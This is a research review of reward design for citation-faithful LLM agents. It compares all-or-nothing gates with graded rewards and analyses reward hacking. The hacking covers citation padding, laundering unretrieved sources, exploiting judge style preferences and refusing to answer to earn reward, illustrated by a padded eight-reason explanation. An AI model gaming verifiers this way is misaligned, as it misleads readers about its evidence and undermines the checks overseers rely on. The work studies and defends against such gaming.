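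The agents had the same starting model and search tools, so obeying a request for citations can't explain the difference between them. But citations didn't affect the outcome-only reward, whereas Naboulsi's hypothesis is about rewarding citations without checking them. The increase from 16.5% to 31.8% therefore shows what can happen when citations don't affect the reward, but it doesn't show that models learned to fake them for credit.

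### How much the gate contributed

Adding the faithfulness score without the gate reduced fabrication from 28.5% to 12.8%, and then adding the gate reduced it to 4.7%. When added in this order, the faithfulness score accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction and the gate for about one third. The split might differ if the researchers had added the gate first, but they didn't test the gate without the faithfulness score.

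They came close to such a test when they varied the weight on the faithfulness score while keeping the gate. With a weight of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, evidence completeness was only 65.3, about the same as after imitation training and well below the 74.2 the agent reached with the usual weight and no gate. Raising the weight to 1.0 increased completeness to 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.05% and the agent hedged more. So a gate alone may do little to make the agent report important evidence. It could still reduce fabrication, because an agent can pass the gate by making a few safe claims, but the researchers give no fabrication rates for these weights.

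The ablation also doesn't compare a gate with partial credit. Even without the gate, a single failed claim turns the faithfulness score for the whole answer negative. In the worked example, one failed claim takes 0.70 points off a correct answer without the gate and 1.70 with it. Both versions are all-or-nothing penalties, so the gate may have helped simply by making the penalty larger, and a heavier ungated penalty might have worked just as well.

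TRACER's ablation removed the gate but kept a form of partial credit, and the share of traceable answers fell by only about 2 points. *MCite-RL* (2026) provides evidence that rewarding citations helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a gate. Without the rewards for citing the right part of an image, a 7-billion-parameter model's citation precision fell from 36.05% to 20.56%, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2%.

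### Missing citations and false ones

Chen, Zhang and Cai don't report separately how many "fabricated" claims had a false citation and how many had no citation. In one of their examples, the agent trained only on correct answers cites a guideline for its first claim, then adds two claims from memory with no citation. One is that a diabetes drug reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

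Missing citations may account for most of the high fabrication rates. The researchers report that between 72% and 98% of claims had a citation, depending on the model. If these are averages for each model, the model with the lowest rate left 28% of its claims uncited. Only models trained without any faithfulness reward had published fabrication rates of 28% or more, so the 72% figure probably belongs to one of them. Missing citations would then make up about nine tenths of that model's fabrication rate. Outcome-only training may have taught the agent mainly to stop citing. If so, a much simpler rule than an entailment gate could prevent this.

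Two physicians reviewed 300 claims and agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, on 91.3% of them, which suggests that the judge was reasonably accurate. But the sample contained only claims with citations and deliberately overrepresented those the judge had rejected, so its fabrication rates don't represent the whole test.

The researchers also checked whether the agent was gaming the reward. It named 2.3 medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for the outcome-only agent, so it hadn't become vaguer. It also didn't mostly copy its sources word for word. The researchers don't report how many claims each agent made, which would show whether the gate had taught the agent to make fewer claims. A claim also passes if any one of its citations supports it, so an agent could pad a claim with citations that don't.

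Another test helps show whether the agents used their evidence. When the researchers replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions, the fully trained agent's accuracy fell by 16.6 points, compared with 8.4 after imitation training and 5.2 after outcome-only training. A reward for supported claims can therefore make a model rely more on its sources, even though the reward doesn't measure that reliance directly. But the agent also does worse when its search fails. With empty search results, its accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 67.8% for the outcome-only agent. The researchers didn't run this test on the version without the gate.

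### All-or-nothing against graded rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with graded ones more directly, although their models write from memory without citing sources. Their reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is zero for any answer that contradicts documents from the web. A 32-billion-parameter model checks for contradictions against the eight passages most relevant to the answer, taken from pages the researchers stored before training.

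The graded alternative, VeriScore, splits the answer into claims and scores it by the share that retrieved passages support. The table shows the percentage of false claims in long answers and the percentage of wrong answers to short questions. For long answers, a separate judge counted as false any claim that its documents didn't support, which is stricter than the test in Binary RAR.

| Model and reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions |
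|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Binary RAR reduced the larger model's false claims by 39.3%, only slightly more than VeriScore's 34%. The gap is wider for the smaller model and for short questions. Part of the advantage on short questions comes from refusals, which receive the full reward because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. After training, the larger model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training.

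The two rewards differed more in how they affected the rest of the model's behaviour. Models trained on VeriScore learned to add true but irrelevant statements, or to replace informative details with general statements that were easy to support. The researchers stopped that training after 1,000 steps because the models were getting worse at other tasks, while training with Binary RAR typically ran for 2,000. This makes the comparison uneven, though more steps with VeriScore would probably have done more damage.

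VeriScore and Binary RAR differ in more than whether they give partial credit. VeriScore requires support, and it checks claims one at a time. The researchers tried three other rewards that help separate these differences:

- **The share of claims that nothing contradicts.** This keeps Binary RAR's standard but gives partial credit. The model learned to write true statements that were less relevant to the question.
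- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge.** The model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. The rating measures the judge's confidence that the answer has no errors, so it isn't partial credit for the share of claims that pass.
- **VeriScore turned into a pass or fail.** An answer passed if its score reached 0.5. The model's general usefulness still suffered, so making a reward all-or-nothing doesn't by itself prevent gaming.

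Binary RAR, an all-or-nothing rule, did better than a partial-credit reward based on the share of uncontradicted claims. This is the closest comparison between the two approaches, but it is inexact because the partial-credit reward scores claims separately, while Binary RAR judges the whole answer at once. The researchers plot these results on a chart of false claims against usefulness but don't give a table of scores.

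### Why "not contradicted" matters

A later version of the paper includes a theoretical argument for Binary RAR. Chen, Asai and colleagues prove that it makes answers with errors less probable while leaving the relative probabilities of error-free answers unchanged. This follows from the training objective, which is the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability in proportion to:

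original probability × e^(reward/β)

All error-free answers receive a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If a detailed answer and a vague one are both error-free and start out equally probable, they stay equally probable.

If the retrieved passages don't mention one true detail in the detailed answer, VeriScore might give that answer 0.9 and the vague answer 1. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the vague answer becomes about 2.7 (e¹) times as probable as the detailed one. Binary RAR still gives both answers 1, because nothing contradicts the detail. A hard gate that required support for every claim would give the detailed answer 0, and the vague answer would become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable.

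Binary RAR therefore protects detailed answers partly by allowing unsupported claims, which a citation gate does not. But Binary RAR also lets a model invent a detail too obscure for the stored pages to mention and still earn the full reward.

Removing answers with errors shifts probability towards short answers, which have fewer places to go wrong, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model dropped mostly false claims. But when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too small, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, so this reward can be gamed too.

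*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a case where hard gates did worse. The researchers trained a model to write shorter answers without losing quality, which they measured with a graded score. With hard gates, the model got the bonus for brevity only if its quality score passed a threshold. At each threshold the researchers tried, the model wrote overly short answers and scored lower on quality than when they multiplied the quality and brevity scores. They also show that the two methods are equivalent when the main reward can only be 0 or 1, so the choice of a hard gate matters most when the underlying score is continuous, such as an entailment probability.

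### Rewarding references that exist

A Stanford student project tested a graded reward for one of the simplest citation checks. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The main part of the reward was:

(real references − 2 × invented references) / all references

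The model also lost up to 0.1 for sentences without citations, and an answer with no references earned −1.

On 40 test questions, with four answers to each, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, then rose to 79.7% by the end of training. Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, so the smaller drop, to 79.7%, may be the fairer estimate. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training fabricated 68.5% of its references, a lower share than the smaller, trained model. Checking that references exist can therefore reduce fabrication without a gate, but it can't supply references that the model hasn't learned.

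The trained model also shifted towards citing famous papers, which are easier to remember. When a question asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that topic. The trained model instead cited well-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Those papers exist, so the citations earned full credit despite being off topic.

The model didn't use a loophole in the reward. An answer earned less than −1 whenever more than two thirds of its references were invented, so most answers would have earned more with no references. The model probably almost never left out its references during training, so the algorithm had little chance to reinforce doing so. A hard gate that gave every answer with an invented reference the same low score would have given this model very little to learn from, since only about 2% of its original answers earned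 a positive reward.

### An experiment to isolate the gate

To isolate the gate's effect, researchers would need to train models that differ only in how the reward combines the results of the checks. *DR Tulu* (2025) tested a citation reward in a similar way. It split a research agent's training into two runs at step 650 and continued both to step 1,300 with identical settings, except that only one had the citation reward. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. These scores measure general answer quality, so they don't show what happened to fabricated citations, but the same design would work for comparing a gate with partial credit.

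Each run would start from the same imitation-trained model and use the same verifier, which would pass or fail each claim. Suppose an answer makes ten claims.

| Run | Correct, 10 of 10 pass | Correct, 9 of 10 pass | Correct, 5 of 10 pass | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Steep partial credit | 1 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Hard gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

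The steep version raises the share of passing claims to the fifth power. If it reduced fabrication as much as the gate did, the gate's benefit would come from punishing errors severely, not from giving exactly zero. If ordinary partial credit did as well as both, the benefit would come simply from checking the claims. *H$^2$R* made a similar comparison between a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate, but for mathematical reasoning.

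The researchers would need to repeat each run several times, because GRPO results vary between runs. They would need to measure fabrication with human reviewers or a judge that wasn't used in training. They would also have to count missing citations, false citations and total claims separately. Otherwise, they could mistake a model that had learned to write less for one that had learned to cite accurately. They would need to test both short and long answers, since a gate that works for answers with three claims may almost never reward answers with thirty.

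## Do models learn to pad their answers with citations?

A model can raise its citation score by adding more citations as well as by choosing better ones. Citation padding means adding citations that add no evidence for a claim, because the reward doesn't penalise them. Padded citations can be real and accurately quoted, so a fall in fabricated citations doesn't rule out padding. Padding wastes the reader's time and hides which source matters. Whether it raises the reward depends on how the verifier treats several citations attached to one claim, and on what else the reward measures.

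### When an extra citation pays

Some verifiers accept a claim if any one of its citations supports it. Chen and colleagues score claims this way for MedAgent-R1, so an extra citation can raise a claim's score but never lower it. Suppose a claim cites only irrelevant sources, and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of such sources. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts a claim with n sources is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% with one source, 14% with three, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

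The errors won't be fully independent in practice. A classifier that misclassifies one passage about a drug may misclassify similar passages in the same way, so ten of them add less than the formula predicts. But a model in training can learn which kinds of passage the classifier tends to accept, rather than citing at random.

The test that measured MedAgent-R1's low fabrication rate also accepts a claim if one citation supports it, so it can't detect padding. Chen and colleagues recognised the risk and added a small penalty for each search, but their checks for gaming don't count citations per claim.

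Other verifiers join the text of all the cited sources and judge it together, as CaRR does. *DR Tulu*, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, does this for each claim. Its citation reward includes a precision score, but the judge gives a single verdict on whether the joined text is relevant to the claim, so one good source can make up for nine irrelevant ones. The share of cited identifiers that exist also counts toward the citation reward, with a weight of 0.4. A report that cites one real source and one invented one scores 0.5 on this part. Citing eight more real sources raises that score to 0.9, which adds 0.16 to the citation reward, whether or not the report needed them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training research agents, uses the same weights.

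A gate that multiplies over every record discourages doubtful citations, just as it discourages doubtful claims. But it does little to discourage trivially true quotations, because it checks whether the source supports a sentence, not whether the reader needs that sentence. A model can write that the picture shows a motorcycle, quote the image description word for word, and pass almost every time.

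An all-or-nothing provenance check alone gives the model no reason to pad its answer with citations, because citing even a safe record adds a small risk of failing the check and brings no benefit. Padding can raise the expected reward only if another part of the reward increases with the number of citations.

### TRACER's bonus for cited tool calls

TRACER's reward has such a part, the R_cite bonus. In the motorcycle example, the model cited two of its four tool calls and earned 1.25. If it had added one sentence about the picture and another about a region of the picture, each quoting a tool output the answer didn't need, R_cite would have risen from 2/4 to 4/4 and the reward to 1.5.

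Skipping the two useless calls would earn the same reward, but the model has to choose its calls before it is clear which will help. Once it has made a useless call, citing the output is the only way to recover the bonus. The local credit strengthens the incentive to pad, because it adds 0.3 for the tokens that requested any cited call. Padding raises the reward for requesting the useless tools from 1.25 to 1.8, so the model learns to call them again.

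The gate limits this incentive. If each padded record passes with probability q, the expected reward is 1.5q², which exceeds 1.25 only when q is above about 91%. TRACER's results imply a pass rate per record close to this after imitation training, so padding with ordinary records at that stage would leave the expected reward roughly unchanged. After reinforcement learning, the implied rate is about 97.5% and the expected reward is 1.43, so the incentive to pad grows as the model gets better at passing the gate. Padding stops helping once the answer has cited every call, because further records only add a risk of failing the gate.

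Yu and colleagues' results don't suggest that padding became common. Most padded records wouldn't match the reference records and would therefore lower precision, yet precision rose to about 89% during reinforcement learning. Even if every unmatched record were padding, that would be only about 0.3 records per answer. Tool calls also fell to about 1.4 per question, which leaves few spare outputs to cite. Removing R_cite lowered precision, but would have raised it if R_cite mainly encouraged padding.

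In one of their examples, the model answered a question about a motorcycle manufacturer after imitation training by describing the image, reading the text in it and searching the web, but it never cited the text reader's output. It could have recovered the lost bonus either by citing that output or by dropping the call to the text reader, and after reinforcement learning it dropped the call.

However, the paper doesn't report the number of records per answer before and after reinforcement learning, and the reference records may also contain some unnecessary citations.

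### An experiment with computable reasons

To see padding develop during training, researchers need to know how good each answer really is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute this exactly.

The model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains personal data. The rules are checked in a fixed order, and the first match decides the request. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can try them all. For each decision, it lists every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any value were removed from the set.

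Suppose a rule blocks any request that sends passwords to a public website without a login, and no other rule applies. The passwords, the public website and the missing login form a minimal sufficient reason for the block. The user's role is irrelevant, so citing it as a reason is padding. Features of the request correspond to the sources in an ordinary citation task.

The exact score is an F1 score, with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of named features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of features the explanation names from the minimal sufficient reason it covers best. Arunkumar and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether an explanation is faithful to the access rules, not whether the named features influenced the model.

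They also built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each with one defect:

- The sufficiency verifier scores how far the named features, taken together, guarantee the decision.
- The recall-only verifier leaves precision out of the exact score.
- The outcome-only verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The noisy verifier randomly misreads which features the explanation names.
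- The coarse verifier treats similar features as one.
- The outdated verifier uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing.
- The model judge uses Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, to read which features the explanation names.

Scoring by sufficiency resembles a rule that combines the text of all the cited sources. Adding a feature never makes a set less sufficient, so naming all ten features earns the full score.

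The researchers first used imitation to teach Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write explanations. They then trained copies of it against the exact score and the flawed verifiers for 150 steps, with eight rollouts per step. The model received only the verifier's reward during training, but the researchers also logged every rollout's exact score. The final test used 96 requests under rules the model had not trained on.

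### What the models learned

With the exact score as its reward, the model improved from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another. It also named fewer features.

With the sufficiency reward, the model learned to name most of the features. In the first run, its sufficiency score on the test requests reached 0.940, while its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. During training, the average number of features per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second.

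One explanation from late in training gives eight reasons why the rules blocked an email: the user was an intern, had no login, had read-only access and had two earlier violations, and the request used the email tool, contained personal data, contained credentials and went to a public website. Only three of these reasons mattered, but the sufficiency verifier gave the explanation 1.00. Its exact score was 0.55, because it had full recall but a precision of 3/8.

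A reader might mistake such an explanation for a thorough one. The average length also fell from 65 words to 57 in the first run, so a monitor that flagged long answers would have missed the problem.

The reward also did little to stop the padding once it had started. At 68 of the 150 steps in the first run, all eight explanations earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

The recall-only reward had a similar effect. The verifier's score reached 0.974 while the exact score fell to 0.692, and the number of features rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Padding is therefore not specific to the sufficiency formula. Both rewards give credit for naming relevant features and have no penalty for naming irrelevant ones.

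The outcome-only reward failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight rollouts earned the same reward and the model got no signal. Its exact score ended at 0.714, but the number of features fell from 6.2 to 4.6. A reward that ignores citations may leave the model prone to citation errors without teaching it to pad. This may also explain why Khan and Bhuyan found no measurable improvement in the search agents they tested, whose training neither penalized nor rewarded citing the wrong passage.

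Using a model as the judge did no measurable harm. The model trained with it scored 0.865, almost the same as the average of 0.871 for the two runs that used the exact score. But the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program then computed their precision and recall. A judge that must decide whether a passage supports a claim can make many more kinds of mistakes.

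### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a simple test can predict these failures before training. The test measures a verifier's selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two texts the higher score. The two texts must differ in their exact scores, and a tie in the verifier's scores counts as half an error. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

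The audit doesn't require a trained model. The researchers used templates to write six types of explanation for each of 60 requests. One type named exactly the right features, one named half of them, and one named every feature. The other three stated only the decision, stated the wrong decision, or named only irrelevant features.

Suppose that four of the ten features matter. An explanation that lists exactly those four has an exact score of 1.00, one that lists only two of them scores 0.67, and one that lists all ten scores 0.57. The recall-only verifier gives them 1.00, 0.50 and 1.00. It correctly ranks the precise explanation above the incomplete one, but it ties the precise explanation with the padded one and wrongly ranks the padded one above the incomplete one. Counting the tie as half an error, that makes 1.5 errors in three comparisons, or a selection error of 0.5 on these texts.

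The audit also measures the average gap between the verifier's score and the exact score (verifier minus exact), which is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one. The table shows the audit and training results side by side. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward | Selection error | Average gap | Final exact score | Features named, start to end |
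|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Noisy (15% misread) | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
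| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The verifiers with selection errors below 0.1 did little or no harm, even when their scores were systematically too high or too low. Group-relative training compares rollouts with one another, so how the verifier ranks them matters more than their absolute scores.

Verifiers can fail in different ways even when their selection errors are similar. The sufficiency and noisy verifiers were close on this measure and did similar damage, but only the sufficiency verifier led to padding. The researchers attribute the difference to the sign of the gap. An optimistic verifier gives too much reward to a behaviour the model can easily produce, so training moves towards it, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes part of the signal.

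They also fitted a formula to the damage, meaning how far a model's final exact score fell below the average of the two runs with the exact reward:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, 55% of the steps had a signal, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.55 ≈ 0.21, compared with actual damage of 0.204. For the outcome-only reward, the formula predicts only about half of the damage. The fit is also weaker evidence than a forecast, because the researchers ran the version of the audit used for it after this first set of training runs.

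They did not test a hard gate. In an audit like this, a gate would probably underrate mostly sound answers, because it gives them 0. It also gives 0 to mostly unsound answers, and each tie between the two would count as half an error. A gate could therefore resist padding and still have a high selection error on long answers, where most attempts fail.

### What the replication confirmed

The researchers rebuilt the training program in different software and ran the sufficiency experiment ten more times. They varied the starting model, the amount of imitation training, the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision. In all ten runs, the model trained on sufficiency had a lower exact score and named more features than its counterpart trained on the exact reward. The score difference exceeded two standard errors in seven runs.

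The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for the gap. In its one run in the new software, the recall-only reward did more damage (0.122) than sufficiency did under the same settings (0.083). Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones for a given selection error, but the ratio was very uncertain.

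More capable models may be more prone to this kind of hacking. Phi-3.5-mini, the weaker of the two starting models, had its score fall by only 0.017 after the standard imitation training, which is within the margin of error. With more imitation training beforehand, its score fell by 0.087. Training the standard version for 300 steps instead of 150 led it to name more features but still did no measurable damage, so padding doesn't always come with a lower score.

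Arunkumar and colleagues also tested models on five real access policies that none of them had seen. The model that had learned to pad still named nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models, though the differences were within the margin of error. These policies have fewer features, so a larger share of the features matters. If four of five features matter, naming all five gives an F1 score of 0.89, while naming only three of the four that matter gives 0.86. A combined score can therefore hide padding when there is little irrelevant material to cite.

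The study shows that padding can emerge quickly under a reward that doesn't penalise it, but its setting is far from ordinary citation. The models had about 4 billion parameters, and a planned test with 8 billion didn't fit on the hardware. These results came from training on artificial rules with ten fixed features. When the researchers trained on real policies instead, the task was too easy to give much signal, and no verifier did measurable damage. A search agent can choose among thousands of passages that support a claim to different degrees, so it has more ways to pad and the verifier has more ways to err.

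### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a precision term, which lowers the reward with each irrelevant citation. The access-rule experiment isolates the effect of this term, because its recall-only reward is the exact score without precision. By the end of training, the recall-only model named 7.4 features per explanation, compared with 3.9 and 3.8 in the two runs that included precision.

*RAG-RL* (2025) awards the model 5 points multiplied by the share of relevant passages it cites, and subtracts 2 points for each irrelevant citation. If two passages are relevant, each is worth 2.5 points, so citing a doubtful passage raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 44% chance of being relevant. If four are relevant, each is worth 1.25 points and the threshold rises to 62%. This scheme requires a list of the relevant passages for every training question, which rarely exists for open-ended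 writing.

A judge can estimate relevance instead. In their work on search agents that may decline to answer, Zhang and colleagues have a model judge rate how redundant or irrelevant an answer's citations are, from 0 to 3. The instructions count a citation as redundant if it repeats information from another citation. This would discourage some padding but also corroboration, and a reader may want two independent sources for a surprising claim.

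A cap on citations is simpler and needs no judgement. CaRR reads at most 20 cited addresses. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of sources and passes a claim if it accepts any one of them. A limit of 20 sources per claim would then let an unsupported claim through 64% of the time, while a limit of three would reduce this to 14%. But a limit of three would also penalise a claim that really combines four sources, and a cap does not prevent trivial sentences that each have one valid citation.

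Penalizing searches discourages an agent from collecting material to pad with, but not from citing what it already has. MedAgent-R1's penalty is also small, at 0.0125 per extra search, while passing the gate adds about 1.7 to the reward for an otherwise sound, correct answer. If one more irrelevant citation has a 5% chance of getting such an answer past the gate, it adds about 0.085 to the expected reward, nearly seven times the search penalty. Removing the penalty raised the fabrication rate only from 4.7% to 5.8%. TRACER could avoid the incentive to cite useless outputs by penalizing every call, whether or not the answer cites it, but this might discourage searches worth trying.

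*DR Tulu* adapts its reward during training. A language model compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalize signs of reward hacking. The paper's example is an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. These new criteria can catch tricks that nobody anticipated. However, the system discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same, so it would drop a criterion against padding if every answer contained the same padding. Similarly, a fixed penalty has no effect in GRPO when every rollout commits the fault.

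A stricter verifier could apply the idea of a minimal sufficient reason by removing each citation in turn and checking whether the remaining ones still support the claim. If they do, the citation is redundant. This needs one extra check per citation, and where two sources each support the claim, the verifier would have to avoid treating both as unnecessary. The test also wouldn't catch a trivial sentence with a single valid source, because that requires judging whether the answer needs the sentence.

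### Testing a strict gate on open-ended text

TRACER's answers are short, and *DR Tulu* writes long reports but uses a graded citation reward, so neither shows whether a model trained with a strict gate would pad a long, open-ended answer with citations. A direct test would train copies of the same imitation-trained model with at least three versions of the gate. One would check every citation separately, one would accept a claim if any citation supports it, and one would check every citation but add a bonus for citing more of the retrieved material.

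The researchers could plant passages in the search results that they know are irrelevant to the question. Any citation of a planted passage would then be an error, just as any citation is false when Naboulsi asks a question that has no correct citation. The rate of these errors at each stage of training would exactly measure one kind of padding. To measure the rest, reviewers who don't know which reward produced an answer could mark its unnecessary sentences and the citations that added nothing.

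The choice of measure could reverse the result. Under Naboulsi's measure, one false citation is enough to fail an answer, so an answer with more citations is more likely to fail even if each one is equally reliable. But the share of citations that are false falls when a model adds easy, genuine ones. The researchers would therefore need to report the number of citations per claim and claims per answer alongside either measure.

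If citations of planted passages and unnecessary sentences became more common only with the bonus, the bonus would be the cause, and removing it might be enough to prevent padding. If they also became more common when the verifier accepted any one supporting citation, but not when it checked each citation separately, the problem would be how the verifier combines citations. If they became more common under all three versions, a strict gate would not be enough, and the reward would need a separate measure of whether each citation is useful.

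## Can checks on source identifiers be satisfied by sources the model never retrieved?

Padding can use sources that the model did retrieve. A model can also cite a real document that it never retrieved during the rollout, which is called citation laundering. The record parses and the source exists, so only a comparison with the log of what the model received can expose the problem. TRACER's gate includes such a comparison, because it requires each cited tool call to have taken place. Other rewards check only that a source exists, or attach little weight to whether the model retrieved it. (*CiteShade* (2026) uses the same term for an attack in which a planted document makes a system attribute a wrong answer to a trusted source.)

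### What format and identifier checks establish

A format check shows only that a program can read the record, and an identifier check shows only that the source exists. Existence is harder to confirm on the open web than in a closed collection of numbered passages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the web addresses cited by eight models with search were invented, as were 10.7% of those cited by two research agents. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of addresses didn't open, but only 3.5% were invented. Most of the other addresses that didn't open had once existed. A check that only tries the link can't distinguish a page that has gone offline from one that never existed.

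References to papers raise a similar problem, because databases record titles and authors in slightly different ways. Goyal's program therefore accepts a reference if it is similar enough to a database entry. On a set of 47 references known to be real or fake, it accepted no fake ones but rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. If its errors are independent, a hard gate using this program would reject about 43% of answers with seven real references.

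Goyal trained the model to cite from memory. A search agent that did the same would be passing off a remembered source as one it had retrieved, without having checked its claim against that source.

Designers can also deal with laundering without penalizing it. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to identify which paper a passage cites, and the model must choose from papers it has already retrieved. *STAMP* discards any cited address that the agent didn't come across during the rollout. Laundered citations then earn no reward, but without a penalty, training doesn't discourage the model from adding them.

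### How HERALD tests a reward

Liu and colleagues built HERALD to find loopholes in a reward before anyone trains a model with it. HERALD edits a saved rollout to break a rule and recomputes the reward. If the edited version scores at least as high as the original, the reward has a loophole. Three detectors each return 1 if their violation is present and 0 otherwise. U detects an answer given without any search. L, the membership check, detects laundering, which is citing a real passage that the search tool never returned in that rollout. F detects a citation of a nonexistent identifier.

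Each kind of violation has its own edit. The first deletes every search and its results but keeps the final answer and its citations. The second replaces a citation with one to a real passage that the model never retrieved, and the third replaces a citation with an invented identifier.

For the laundering edit, a program proposes up to eight passages that share words with the question and the model's answer. The program has no access to the reference answer or the passages the benchmark's annotators marked as evidence. Liu and colleagues report results for the first proposal and for the one that earns the highest reward. The second result is a worst case because choosing that proposal requires access to the reward, which uses the annotators' information.

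The base reward is a weighted sum:

R₀ = 1.15 × answer quality + 1.05 × grounding + 0.30 × output rules − 0.04 × tool cost − 0.80 × invalid actions − 0.55 × violation rate − 0.004 × length

The violation rate is the average of seven yes-or-no flags, and L is one of them. Laundering a citation therefore already lowers the reward by 0.55/7, or about 0.08, but a modest rise in the grounding score can outweigh that. The researchers strengthen a check by subtracting a separate penalty of 1.6 for U, 1.2 for L or 1.0 for F.

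### What the audit found

The saved rollouts came from Qwen3-8B answering questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and the similar benchmark MuSiQue. Of 600 different questions, 593 had rollouts in which each edit triggered the intended detectors and no others. The table gives the percentage of edits that scored at least as high as the original.

| Reward | Searches deleted | Invented identifier | Laundered, first proposal | Laundered, best-scoring proposal |
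|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | 0 | 4.30 | 6.66 |
| Base + L penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base + U, L and F penalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full set of penalties | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 3.37 |

Simpler rewards did much worse. With a reward for correct answers alone, all three edits always succeeded, because they left the answer unchanged. When the reward also included a penalty for tool calls, deleting the searches raised the reward.

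The base reward rejected every deleted search and every invented identifier. It also rejected most laundered citations, and even the best-scoring proposal lowered the reward by 0.489 on average, so the loophole is confined to a minority of cases. Adding only the penalties for U and F left the worst-case rate at 6.66%, while the penalty for L alone brought it to zero. A quarter of the L penalty reduced the rate only to 4.0%, and half of it only to 3.2%.

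Observing no cases doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.50%, a sample of 593 independent questions would still contain no cases about 5% of the time, so the researchers give 0.50% as the upper bound.

The loophole appeared across models. On saved HotpotQA rollouts from four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the worst-case rate ranged from 10.57% to 19.60% under the base reward and was again zero with the L penalty. The rate also depends on the strength of the attack. On the original questions, adding sixteen proposals from BM25, a standard keyword-search method, raised the worst-case rate to 13.74%.

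### How an added penalty can weaken a reward

The full set includes more penalties than the others in the table, yet it missed some laundered citations. For example, in one rollout on a MuSiQue question, the edit replaced the citation with an unretrieved passage, and the base reward rose by 0.81375.

A rise of 0.775 in the grounding score would produce exactly this increase (1.05 × 0.775). The original had probably cited a passage that the annotators hadn't marked as evidence, and the edit replaced it with one they had marked. In that case, the edit would turn on the flag for laundering and turn off the one for disagreeing with the annotators, leaving the violation rate unchanged. The base reward would then have been higher for the laundered citation because it named a better source than the model had found. When Liu and colleagues used the base reward to choose between originals and edits,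 they chose 7.32% of the word-matched edits and 0.84% of those that used random passages, which is consistent with this explanation.

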